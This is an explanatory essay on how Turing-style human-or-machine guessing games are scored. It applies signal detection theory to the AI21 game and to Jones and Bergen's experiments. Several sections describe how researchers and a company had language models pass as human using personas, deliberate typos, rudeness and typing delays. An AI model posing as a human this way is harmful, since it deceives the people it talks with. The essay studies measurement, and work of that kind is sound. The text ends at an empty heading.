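# What mass human-versus-machine guessing games actually measure

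## What is a human-or-machine guessing game, and how is it scored?

In a human-or-machine guessing game, a person (the judge) exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner (the witness) and then decides whether that partner is a human or a computer program. The games descend from the "imitation game" that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, now better known as the Turing test. Since 2023, researchers and companies have run them online using large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, as the machine witnesses. Some of these games had a few dozen players, and one had more than a million. The same score can mean quite different things depending on what the judge had to choose between and how well random guessing would have done, yet people often cite the scores as proof that AI passes the Turing test.

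### Turing's game and Turing's forecast

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, and must say which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. The answers are typed so that the players' voices don't identify them. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before.

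Turing's criterion compares the machine with a man who pretends to be a woman in the same game, and it sets no fixed percentage. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in four games out of ten, the machine has to fool them in four out of ten. If the man succeeds only once in ten games, once in ten is enough for the machine.

Turing did not fully specify the set-up. In his first description, the machine seems to take over the man's task of passing for a woman, but later in the paper a man takes the woman's place as the machine's rival. Most modern versions have the machine pretend to be a person of some kind. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, see a trade-off in having a man and a machine both pretend to be women. This is fairer to the machine because both have to deceive, but an interrogator who is looking for a woman may not suspect that a machine is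 present and may ask less probing questions.

From the start, resembling a human counted for more in these games than ability. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. A machine that answered immediately and correctly would have revealed that it wasn't human.

The best-known number in Turing's paper comes from a different passage, where he forecast that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This forecast for the end of the century was fairly modest, since an interrogator who is right 70% of the time still does better than the 50% expected from guessing. Later writers often merge the forecast with Turing's criterion. Jones and Bergen, for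 example, wrote in 2023 of "Turing's criterion" of a 30% error rate, though they doubted that 30% was a sensible benchmark. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, observe that Turing set no strict numerical threshold, but that later interpretations cite one of about 67 to 70% correct. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, state explicitly that the five-minute, 70% figure belongs to a separate prediction. The five-minute limit in many modern games also comes from this forecast, since Turing set no time limit when he first described the game.

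Turing foresaw that the game could be scored by using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right. He put the idea aside because he was asking about imaginable computers, not the ones then in working order.

Others took up the game once there were programs to test. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, matched patterns in the user's messages and filled in stock replies in the style of a psychotherapist. PARRY, from 1972, used similar methods to imitate a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. From 1991, the Loebner Prize turned the game into an annual contest in which chatbots tried to fool a panel of human judges. Its organisers awarded minor prizes every year but never the grand prize, and the contest ended in 2019 or 2020 (accounts differ). Rahimov and colleagues recount critics' complaints that the contest encouraged ELIZA-style gimmicks and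 relied on untrained judges who decided in haste. A claim that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test was widely publicised in 2014. Such claims mostly led to arguments about whether the test measured intelligence at all.

### One partner or two

Modern games come in two formats. In a one-partner game, which many papers call a two-party test, the judge talks to a single witness and answers "human" or "machine". Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran their 2023 game this way on a public website. When the site paired two people, it randomly made one the judge and the other the witness, whose task was to convince the judge that they were human. Anyone paired with a machine became the judge. The judge wrote first, and the conversation could last up to five minutes. The judge then gave a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 100 and, optionally,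 a reason. In the AI21 game, the largest so far, the roles aren't separate, and the two partners question each other.

The usual score in this format is the judged-human rate, the share of games in which judges call a given witness human. A judge with no skill can produce any rate, depending on how readily they trust witnesses. Tossing a coin gives a rate of about 50%, for example, while trusting everybody gives 100%. The rate for a machine therefore has to be compared with the rate for real people in the same game. In the 2023 study, judges called GPT-4 human in 49.7% of its games when it was given the best of the instructions that the researchers wrote for it. That is close to the coin-toss rate, but the judges called real people human in 66% of games, so they could tell the two apart, though not very well.

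The base rate, the share of partners that are machines, also complicates scoring. Of the 4,730 games that Jones and Bergen analysed in 2023, only 793 had a human partner, so about 83% of the partners were machines. Some players reported that a run of machine partners had led them to expect another, and the researchers dropped 2,104 games in which the judge had met a machine three times in a row. Even in the remaining games, judges leaned towards "machine", which lowers the judged-human rate for both people and programs.

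In a side-by-side game, the judge talks to one person and one machine at once and picks the human. This format, called a three-party test in many papers, is closer to Turing's own design. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, showed the judge a split screen with a conversation on each side. The person and the machine each tried to convince the judge that they were the human, and neither could see the other's conversation. The score is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Because the judge must pick one of the two, the win rate and the judge's accuracy add up to 100%.

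In this format, random guessing does give 50%. Every pair contains exactly one machine, and the judge knows it, so a suspicious judge cannot call both witnesses machines. The judge may still prefer the left or right window, but researchers can cancel that out by shuffling the sides. Jones and Bergen also expected the format to be harder for the machine because the judge can compare its answers with a real person's, while a judge with only one partner has to rely on a mental picture of how people write.

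The human witness's job also varies between side-by-side games. In the version Rahimov and colleagues built, the witness and the judge work together to identify the machine, much as the woman in Turing's original game helps the interrogator.

### Why percent correct misleads

A judge who answers "machine" every time shows no skill at telling people from machines, yet a study that counted only the games with machines would report perfect detection. If all games were counted, the same judge would score 50% with equal numbers of people and machines, and 83% with the 2023 mix of partners.

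Psychologists met this problem long ago in studies of hearing, where a listener has to say whether a faint tone was there. Their answer, signal detection theory, separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer or the other. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the method. Under this theory, each conversation in a guessing game leaves the judge with an impression of how machine-like the partner was. Machines seem more machine-like on average, but the impressions vary from game to game, and some people seem more machine-like than some machines. The judge has a cut-off, knowingly or not, and says "machine" whenever the impression passes it.

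Two proportions summarize the judge's verdicts. The hit rate is the share of machine games in which the judge says "machine", and the false-alarm rate is the share of human games in which the judge says the same. Lowering the cut-off for saying "machine" raises both rates. The hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the judge gets better at telling machines from humans.

Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is

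d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. It is the number of standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above or below the middle at which that proportion of the curve lies to the left. So z of 0.50 is 0, z of 0.84 is about 1 and z of 0.16 is about −1. If the impressions from machines form one bell curve and those from people another, d' is the distance between the two peaks. A d' of 0 means that the judge cannot separate people from machines, and larger values mean better separation.

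Response bias, the lean towards one answer whatever the evidence, is

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

If a correct "machine" answer counts as a hit, a negative c means that players lean towards answering "machine", a positive c means that they lean towards "human", and a c of 0 means that they lean towards neither. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values.

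A hypothetical judge plays 100 games with machines and 100 with people, and answers "machine" in 70 of the games with machines and 40 of the games with people. The judge is therefore right 70 times about machines and 60 times about people, for a total of 130 out of 200, or 65%. The z of 0.70 is 0.52 and the z of 0.40 is −0.25, so d' is about 0.78 and c is about −0.14, which indicates a slight bias towards answering "machine".

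| Judge (invented) | Says "machine" to machines | Says "machine" to people | Percent correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly suspicious | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 65% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Very suspicious | 98 of 100 | 68 of 100 | 65% | 1.59 | −1.26 |
| Always says "machine" | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% | 0 | undefined |

The first two judges have the same percent correct, but by this measure the second separates people from machines twice as well and loses that advantage by using an extreme cut-off. For the third judge, z is infinite, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers set d' to 0 in that case. With the 2023 mix of partners, the first judge would score about 68%, well below the 83% for the judge who always gives the same answer.

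The measure d' assumes that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Researchers cannot check this from plain "human or machine" verdicts. They need graded answers, such as the confidence ratings that many of these games already collect. Almost half the players in the 2023 game played only once, which is far too little to calculate a personal d', so researchers combine the verdicts of many people. Mixing trusting judges with suspicious ones tends to make the combined d' too low.

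*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows why it helps to report sensitivity and bias separately. The study put 786 people into small group chats, some with unannounced AI teammates, and afterwards asked them which teammates were human and which were AI. Participants labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human ones as AI, which gives a d' of 0.117, too small to distinguish from zero. They seldom called anyone an AI, so the low hit rate alone doesn't show that the machines had thoroughly fooled them. Yan and colleagues describe the lean towards "human" as slight because an older bias measure, β, was 1.065, where 1 means no bias. But β is always close to 1 when d' is close to 0, however strong the lean. The same two rates give a c of about 0.5, which is not slight. Part of that comes from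 counting "not sure" answers as failures to say "AI", but c is still nearly 0.4 without them.

For side-by-side games, signal detection theory gives a direct link:

accuracy = Φ(d'/√2)

Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into the proportion to its left. The judge now has two impressions and names the more machine-like witness as the machine. The two impressions lie d' apart on average, but each varies randomly, so the difference between them varies √2 times as much as either one alone. The invented judge's d' of 0.78 divided by 1.41 is 0.55, and Φ of 0.55 is about 0.71. A judge who scores 65% in one format should therefore score 71% in the other without being any more perceptive, and the machine's win rate would be 29%. Turing's 70%, treated the same way, corresponds to a d' of about 0.74.

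The formula assumes that the judge favours neither window and that having a real person alongside does not change how the judge reads the machine, though Jones and Bergen expect that it does. Published values of d' are also not always directly comparable. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) computes d' directly from choices between two written answers and describes no correction by √2, so its values run larger than those from a one-partner game with equally good judges.

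### What it means to pass

Turing's criterion would require a run of man-woman games for comparison. Jones and Bergen used a simpler rule in 2025, under which a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, meaning that any shortfall is small enough to be luck. A pass therefore means that the game didn't reveal a clear difference between the machine and a human, which can happen for many reasons. If judges guess at random, for example, every machine passes. In a one-partner game, as the same researchers pointed out in 2023, even a witness who said nothing could reach 50% that way. More generally, Zhao and colleagues distinguish between text that carries no trace of its source and text that carries a trace the judge misses.

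Small samples make passing easier still. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one particular person, an author of the paper, and had 20 friends and colleagues chat with the author and the system together. They picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, or 65%. With so few rounds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, which includes the 50% expected from pure guessing. The same 65% over 200 rounds would be very strong evidence that judges could tell the difference. The researchers say the study could detect only large effects, and they do not claim that the system passed.

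The usual check on the judges is to include a machine that should lose. If judges can't pick the human over ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, then we can't conclude anything about a modern model from their failure to pick the human over it. In the 2025 study, ELIZA's win rate was 23%, significantly below 50% in both groups of participants, so the judges were paying enough attention to notice a large difference.

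It is debatable how reassuring the 23% figure is. Rahimov and colleagues treat it as a warning, because judges who take ELIZA for the human in nearly a quarter of games may be poor judges of anything subtler. Jones and Bergen read the transcripts and found that many of these judges chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. Both points seem right. Converted with the formula above, an accuracy of 77% is a d' of only about 1. In the one-partner game of 2023, judges called ELIZA human 22% of the time and real people human 66% of the time, which gives a d' of about 1.2, so the modest figure is not specific to one format. This kind of check rules out inattentive judges, but it cannot show that the judges would have noticed a small difference.

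One way around the problem is to require a win rate significantly above 50%, which guessing cannot explain. GPT-4.5 achieved this in 2025 when it was instructed to play a human character. Rahimov and colleagues object that a machine should never beat 50% and that such a score shows a badly run experiment. But judges with mistaken ideas about how machines write will be wrong more often than not even in a well-run experiment, so the objection goes too far. Still, a score above 50% is not evidence that the two witnesses are indistinguishable, because it means the judges noticed a difference and mistook the machine's traits for human ones.

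## What did the largest game find?

In April 2023 AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that develops language models, released a web game called *Human or Not?* Players chatted for two minutes with either another player or a bot, then guessed which it was. More than 1.5 million people played in the first month and made over 10 million guesses. AI21 Labs later reported totals of more than two million players and 15 million conversations. At the launch, AI21 Labs (2023) promised a detailed research report. The main account it published is *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by company staff.

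### Two minutes with a stranger

The rules kept the chats fast and short. Players took turns sending messages of at most 100 characters, each within 20 seconds. In most chats each side sent four or five messages, so a player usually had no more than about 500 characters of the partner's writing to judge. Amos Meron, who created the game, told the Israeli news site NoCamels that two minutes was the sweet spot. He said a shorter chat would have allowed only a couple of exchanges, while a longer one might have bored the players and exposed the bots' flaws, so the designers knew that the time limit helped the bots.

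Players did not register, could play as often as they liked and had no leaderboard. The only score they saw was how many of their guesses had been right. After each guess, the game revealed whether the partner had been a person or a bot, as Meron explained under Lang's Product Hunt launch post, *Human or Not?*. The game also suggested random opening lines to both people and bots so that the chats would not all start the same way.

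Both partners were judge and witness at once. Jones and Bergen point out that players therefore had to spend part of their two minutes trying to show that they were human. Rahimov and colleagues add that the forced turn-taking made people and bots artificially alike. This is plausible, because people who chat freely often send several short messages in a row, which these rules prevented.

### Bots with jobs, tempers and local weather

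Meron's team wrote a character for each bot, with details such as a name, age, job and home town. Maria was a witty, sassy 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who misspelled words, never used capitals and refused to answer factual questions. Henry was a 41-year-old vet in Honolulu, and his instructions included that day's local weather, headlines and popular tweets so that the bot could chat about current events. If a player asked for facts that weren't in the instructions, the bot was supposed to tell them rudely to use Google.

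Some bots wrote perfect English and others made deliberate mistakes. Meron told NoCamels that the mistakes were "smart typos", such as a G in place of the H next to it on the keyboard. The software delayed each reply to imitate human typing speed, and some bots left the chat if the player "offended" them or the conversation became repetitive.

Some bots weren't trying to pass for ordinary people. One played Moses, recruiting companions for the journey to the promised land. Another claimed to be the player's future self, warning of great danger. These characters made the game more fun for returning players, but the average included their results along with Maria's and Henry's.

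Rahimov and colleagues object that the characters, slang and delays made the game a test of deception strategies instead of the models' own ability to talk like people. Meron would probably not have disputed this, having told NoCamels that bots that wrote like ChatGPT would never fool anybody. The score therefore measures the models together with the techniques used to disguise them.

### What the scores amount to

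Players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They called real people human 73% of the time and bots human 40% of the time, so they identified bots correctly in 60% of games with a bot.

Jannai and colleagues describe the 60% score on bots as not much higher than chance, but that score also depends on how readily players answer "human". It is more informative to compare how often players answered "human" for people (73%) and for bots (40%). If "machine" answers to bots count as hits (0.60) and "machine" answers to people as false alarms (0.27), d' is 0.25 + 0.61, or about 0.87, so players could tell people from bots, though far from reliably. The response bias c is about 0.18, a slight lean towards "human".

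Jannai and colleagues also compare the 68% with Turing's forecast of no more than 70%. They note that Turing allowed five minutes and they allowed two, but the formats also differ, because Turing's interrogator had two witnesses. The conversion formula for side-by-side games turns a d' of 0.87 into an accuracy of about 73%, so the AI21 players did slightly better than Turing forecast for an average interrogator, in less than half the time. The conversion is approximate, but it means the 68% can't be taken as fulfilling the forecast.

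### How many of the partners were bots?

The white paper does not give the share of games that players spent with bots, but the three percentages imply it. If p is the share of guesses that were about bots, then

0.68 = 0.60p + 0.73(1 − p)

and so p = (0.73 − 0.68)/(0.73 − 0.60), or about 38%. Because the published scores are whole percentages, the true share could be anywhere from about 31% to 46%.

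Jannai and colleagues say, however, that players knew they were facing AI "at least half the time". Both figures can be right if one counts guesses and the other counts chats. A chat between two people produces two guesses, while a chat with a bot produces one. Of every 100 guesses, 38 would come from 38 chats with bots and 62 from 31 chats between people, so bots would have taken part in 38 of 69 chats, a little over half. The white paper gives "over 10 million" for both conversations and guesses, which suggests that its writers did not carefully distinguish the two counts.

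For a player, the relevant figure is the share of guesses made about bots, because it is the chance that the next partner is a bot. Players who expected a bot at least half the time were too suspicious. This share also makes the headline score of 68% less impressive. If 62% of partners were people, a player who always answered "human" would have been right in 62% of games, only six points below that score.

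### "32% of people can't tell"

AI21 Labs announced the results on 31 May 2023, claiming in the headline that 32% of people can't tell a human from an AI. The technology news site VentureBeat repeated the claim, writing "a whopping 32% of people". The figure is actually the share of guesses that were wrong, calculated by subtracting the 68% that were right from 100%, and doesn't measure how many people can't tell the difference.

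The company would have had to look at individual players' results over many games to find out how many people can't tell the difference. An overall error rate of 32% fits very different populations. Perhaps 64% of players guessed at random and were wrong half the time, while the rest never made a mistake. Or perhaps every player was wrong in 32% of games, in which case everybody could tell the difference to some extent. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but the published figures don't show where.

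The 32% isn't the rate at which bots fooled players either, because it includes the games in which a player took a real person for a bot. With the mix of partners inferred above, those games account for about half of all the wrong guesses. The figure for fooled players is 40% of games with bots. (Rahimov and colleagues, who criticise the game at length, give the share of correct guesses about bots as 62% instead of 60%.)

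### People who posed as bots

Many players amused themselves by pretending to be machines. Variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in messages from humans. Players also wrote with careful spelling and punctuation, pretended not to know slang, and refused to give opinions or personal details. Others were rude. A reporter for CTech, another Israeli news site, tried the game at its launch and asked a partner who Alan Turing was. The partner answered "Your father" and the chat ended. The reporter correctly guessed that the partner was a person.

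The stock phrases usually failed to fool partners. In 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, Jannai and colleagues found that partners recognised players who used these phrases as human 75.3% of the time, slightly more often than the average of 73%. The players most often mistaken for bots commonly reused replies that bots had given them in earlier games. A partner who answered "machine" to one of these replies was wrong by the rules of the game, even though a machine had written the words.

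Successful impostors of this kind lower the 73%. They also affect the score for bots, because players who know that people pose as machines have a reason to answer "human" even when a message sounds machine-like. AI21 Labs reported that as people kept playing, they came to associate bot-like behaviour with humans acting as bots. When a bot's message made no sense and seemed "too dumb", players often concluded that a person was putting on an act. Jones and Bergen found the same trolling in their 2023 game, where some judges gave it as their reason for answering "human", and warned that their results may therefore underestimate people and overestimate AI. The d' of 0.87 is probably also lower than players would have reached if everyone had been trying to come across as human, but nobody can work out by how much, because the white paper doesn't report how many players posed as bots.

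Players who pretended to be bots don't seem to have been worse judges. They recognised 80.5% of people and 54.6% of bots, and Jannai and colleagues describe the second figure as a drop. But the two rates together give a d' of about 0.98, a little above the overall value, with a stronger bias towards answering "human". One possible reason is that pretending helped these players test their partners. AI21 Labs noted that many did it to see how the partner would react.

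The designers had worried that people would pose as bots, so they decided not to tell players what their partner had guessed. Otherwise, people who posed as bots would have learned each time whether the trick had worked, and fooling the partner could have become the aim of the game. Jannai and colleagues suspect that the imitation would have been worse without this precaution. They also considered a ranking that would penalise players whom partners mistook for bots, but thought it might introduce new biases.

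Judges were mistaking hidden humans for machines well before AI21's game. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* presents transcripts of this error, known as the confederate effect, from a June 2012 contest at Bletchley Park in England. So it would be wrong to blame impostors for all of the 27% of games in which AI21's players called a person a bot.

### What millions of guesses can settle

A very large sample nearly eliminates random error. AI21 Labs calculated its scores from the first two million of the 10 or 15 million conversations and guesses. If 38% of those two million guesses were about bots, chance would shift the 60% figure for bots by only about a tenth of a percentage point either way, or somewhat more because many guesses came from the same people. In the 20-round study by Wellyanto and colleagues, the uncertainty was around 20 points either way.

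But a large number of players does not correct for differences between people who chose to play and people who didn't. Meng's *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* estimates that a survey asking 1% of eligible US voters, about 2.3 million people, whether they preferred Trump would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400, which has a margin of error of about five points. This is because willingness to answer was very slightly related to voting preference. Meng warns that more data can therefore make people more confident in a wrong result. Nobody knows how strongly skill at spotting bots was related to the decision to play *Human or Not?*, so the error there could be smaller or larger.

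The overall score seems to have depended on the mix of players. Among the countries with the most players, France had the highest share of correct guesses, at 71.3%, and India the lowest, at 63.5%. AI21 Labs also reported that younger people did slightly better than older people and women slightly better than men, but it is unclear where these figures came from, since the game had no registration.

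The 1.5 million players made ten million guesses, an average of nearly seven each, and keen players presumably made many more. Because the 68% is an average over guesses, those players count for more in it, and they had practised with feedback after every game. The figure may therefore be quite different from the success rate of a typical person meeting a bot for the first time.

The machine results are also an average. The pool included GPT-4, AI21's Jurassic-2 and models from Cohere, playing many different characters. The white paper gives no separate scores for them, so some bots may have fooled most of their partners while others fooled hardly anyone. It gives success rates for various topics and tactics, but no results for first games alone. As Jones and Bergen point out, the game also didn't include a deliberately weak bot like ELIZA, so there is no check on how attentive the players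 were. However, a d' of 0.87 rules out that all of them were simply guessing.

Jones and Bergen also tried one of AI21's published sets of instructions in their own five-minute game, with GPT-4 as the model. Judges called it human in 21% of 43 games, about as often as they called ELIZA human, whereas AI21's players had called the company's bots human 40% of the time. The difference suggests that the 40% figure can't be carried over to another game. It doesn't show that the instructions were bad, because the sample is small and the judges met mostly machines and leaned towards answering "machine".

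Jannai and colleagues hoped that others would reuse their set-up to track the progress of AI over the years. Something close to that has happened. AI21 Labs closed its game in June 2023, and a two-person team then built an unrelated site with the same name and a similar look. Oleg (2026), in *Human or Not*, an account by the site's programmer, reports that players called its bots human about 41 to 42% of the time. In autumn 2026 the site's live score page, Human or Not's *The Turner Index*, showed 35% for the latest week, with bots running on models from Google and OpenAI. (The page calls this the share "of users" who failed to detect AI, the same slip as in 2023, since it counts games.)

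Language models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026, yet the rate did not go up. The two sites had different bots and different players, and the newer one doesn't publish how often its players call real people human, so there is no d' to compare. Still, a rate that stayed around 40% through those three years does not measure the models alone. The 35% was also four points higher than the week before. With nearly 100,000 games against AI in a week, luck cannot explain that jump. Oleg says the rate changes as the team tries different models and instructions, which is a more likely cause.

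## Can people pick the human when both answer side by side?

Players of *Human or Not?* met one partner at a time, so they never saw a bot's answers next to a person's. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with the same one-partner format. Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each person played only once. This avoided two complications of their 2023 game, in which some judges had practised and some had met a long run of machines. About a fifth of the participants acted as human witnesses. The rest were judges, each randomly assigned to talk to a person, GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5 or ELIZA.

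Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of its games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 had passed, because its rate was not significantly below 50% and ELIZA's was. But the judges called people human significantly more often than they called GPT-4 human. The rates for GPT-4 and people give a d' of about 0.34, much lower than the AI21 players' 0.87 but above zero. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*, would count a one-partner game as passed only if judges call the machine human at least as often as they call people human. GPT-4 did not meet that standard, because its rate was about four-fifths of the human rate.

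Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) added a second experiment, with undergraduates as judges, in the final version of the paper, which kept the same title. They gave the earlier instructions to a newer model, GPT-4o. This time the machine reached the human rate. Judges called it human in 77% of games and called real people human in 71%.

### Why a second witness should help the judge

A side-by-side game gives the judge a real person for comparison and makes it clear that one of the two witnesses is a machine. The judges in 2024 were told only that they would be matched at random with a human or an AI, so they didn't know that about three-quarters of them were talking to a machine. A trusting judge could therefore call almost any witness human, which is impossible when the judge has to reject one of two witnesses.

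Machines did badly in early side-by-side tests. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes one in which GPT-4 Turbo played a student at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. According to Rahimov and colleagues, judges identified it as the machine 97% of the time. In a ten-round test by Restrepo Echavarría, judges identified ChatGPT-4 nine times. Giunti calculates that this result is compatible with a true detection rate from 56% to 99%. He adds that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions, so failing with one set doesn't prove that the model can't pass.

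A second witness can help the machine, though, because the machine's score then depends partly on how human its rival seems. A curt or uncooperative person can lose a game that a livelier one would have won. Jones and Bergen gave this as a reason for using a single witness in 2024.

### The five-minute experiments

The main side-by-side study is Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, more than a year after the preprint. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses in advance. They ran the study with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who received course credit, and repeated it with 158 paid participants from Prolific. The undergraduates were 21 years old on average and the online participants 39.

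Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as witness. Judges started both conversations, which lasted up to five minutes, with messages limited to 300 characters. They then picked the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Nobody told them whether they were right. After exclusions, the researchers analysed 1,023 games. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical judge saw about four replies from each witness before deciding.

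The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and Llama each played both with and without a persona prompt (instructions describing a human character to imitate). Each participant judged four rounds, facing GPT-4.5 with the persona once, Llama with the persona once, one of those two models without it once, and either GPT-4o or ELIZA once.

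The table lists the win rates, and its last column gives the overall rates as d'. A negative d' means judges tended to mistake the machine for the human.

| Machine | Overall | Undergraduates | Online participants | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% | 0.5 |
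| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% | 1.1 |

GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half of its games in both groups, a much stronger result than the pass rule requires.

Llama's pass is less secure. With the persona, it clearly beat its human rivals among the online participants but won only 49 of 108 games among the undergraduates. That counts as a pass because it is not significantly below half. With so few games, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%, and GPT-4.5 scored 36% overall without a persona. The same rule would also pass both models without a persona among the online participants, where they played just 70 and 76 games and neither scored significantly below 50%. Both clearly failed among the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen say only that these versions did not robustly pass. GPT-4.5 without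 the persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

The undergraduates did better than the online participants against every machine, by between 6 and 21 percentage points. Jones and Bergen suggest that sharing a campus helped, because a student can ask another student about the latest slang or places to have lunch. They had tried to reduce this advantage by giving the language models the current list of psychology courses. The undergraduates may also have had a better idea of how a 19-year-old, the character in the persona prompt, would write. But they also did better against ELIZA, which played no such character, and age had no consistent effect on accuracy across the two groups. Despite doing better than the online participants, the students still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student most of the time.

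### What the persona prompt adds

The persona is a terse, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, knows internet culture and claims to know little else. Jones and Bergen chose it after testing five prompts on seven language models in an exploratory study. For the main experiments, they kept the two models and the persona prompt that had done best. New participants judged these, so the 73% isn't just the luckiest result of the exploratory study. But it is the score of a combination selected for its success, and other prompts or models might have done much worse.

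In the version "without persona", the model still received instructions saying that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also received the rules that human players saw, a description of the screen, and news from after its training. The persona added a character and a writing style. With it, the win rate rose from 36% to 73% for GPT-4.5 and from 38% to 56% for Llama.

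GPT-4o provides a rougher comparison. In the side-by-side study, it had no persona, and undergraduates picked it as the human in 17% of games. In the one-partner experiment that Jones and colleagues ran with undergraduates, it had a persona, and judges called it human slightly more often than they called people human. The conversion formula translates those one-partner rates into a side-by-side win rate of about 55%. The judges and experiments differed, but a gap that large suggests that GPT-4o's poor side-by-side score had more to do with its instructions than with the model.

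Jones and Bergen were already refining such characters in their 2023 game, for which Giunti counts 45 prompts. They developed the most successful prompt in stages, by studying transcripts and judges' verdicts, and then adapted it for the 2024 test. This earlier character was young, sassy and blunt, typed mostly in lower case, made spelling mistakes and was bad at maths. Its instructions ruled out dated slang such as "innit" and warned against using too much slang early in the conversation. For each game, the software added a name and an American city, favouring cities where people were likely to be playing at that hour.

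As in AI21's game, the software delayed its replies to seem human. In 2024, it waited one second, plus about 0.3 seconds per character of its reply, 0.03 seconds per character of the message it was answering, and a random pause to simulate thinking. A 30-character reply to a 50-character question therefore took about 11.5 seconds plus the pause. The 2026 study also based its delays on the length of both messages.

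Because of these delays, a terse character also saves time. At the 2024 typing speed, a reply of the full 300 characters would have taken a minute and a half of the five minutes. Short replies leave time for more questions, but they also give the judge very little text to examine. Four replies of 30 characters contain less text than one message of the maximum length. Neither study separates the effect of short replies from that of the slang or the personality, so it isn't clear which part of the persona mattered most.

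Giving a model a persona doesn't guarantee that it will pass as human. GPT-4 Turbo had a persona in the test where judges identified it 97% of the time, and its instructions told it not to act like an assistant. That test differed in other ways, including having no time limit, so the persona may not have caused the failure. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with Jones's claim, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from people. Jones and Bergen say it remains an open question how far their results depend on this particular prompt.

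### Did the model pass, or the prompt's author?

If GPT-4.5 fails with one set of instructions and wins with another, perhaps the credit belongs to whoever wrote the second set. Rahimov and colleagues had already made a similar complaint about AI21's bots and then about the 2024 test. They argued that tests using ready-made characters measure deception strategies, not a model's own ability to talk like a person. Their complaint is stronger for the side-by-side study because it shows how badly the models did without the character.

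Jones and Bergen reply that all AI systems need some programming or instruction, and that people wrote ELIZA's rules as well. With no instructions at all, a language model would fail trivially by identifying itself as an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, which would then need no persona prompt. Judges would see the same messages, so Jones and Bergen don't think the conclusions would be substantively different.

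They do concede that the failures without a persona are significant. Those models had been told what the test was and what they had to achieve, yet they didn't work out which behaviour would seem human. Bergen told UC San Diego that models have the ability to appear human but perhaps less ability to figure out what that takes. In these experiments, the figuring out was largely done by researchers who had studied hundreds of earlier conversations. (In a Finnish test, discussed below with the clues that judges use, a language model wrote the persona prompt.)

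The reply is convincing if the aim is to find out whether people can recognise a machine set up to fool them, since the judge sees only the messages and anyone who wants to deceive people can write or copy a prompt. It is less convincing if the score is meant to measure what a model can do unaided, because someone had to tell the model what kind of person to be.

The model mattered as well as the prompt, since GPT-4.5 evidently made better use of the same persona instructions than Llama did. The two did about equally well without the persona, but with it GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and Llama 56%, a difference too large to put down to chance. In 2024, however, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than GPT-3.5 when both had the same persona, so a newer model doesn't always gain more from a good prompt.

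Jones and Bergen also argue that a machine can't win side-by-side games through superficial tricks of grammar and vocabulary alone, because it must seem more human than half of the people it competes with, not just plausibly human. This doesn't quite follow, because if judges decide mainly by style, a machine with the right style can beat a person without it even if it does nothing else especially well. Llama's lower score is better evidence that something beyond the wording of the prompt mattered, but that could simply be a more consistent style.

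### What a win rate above 50% means

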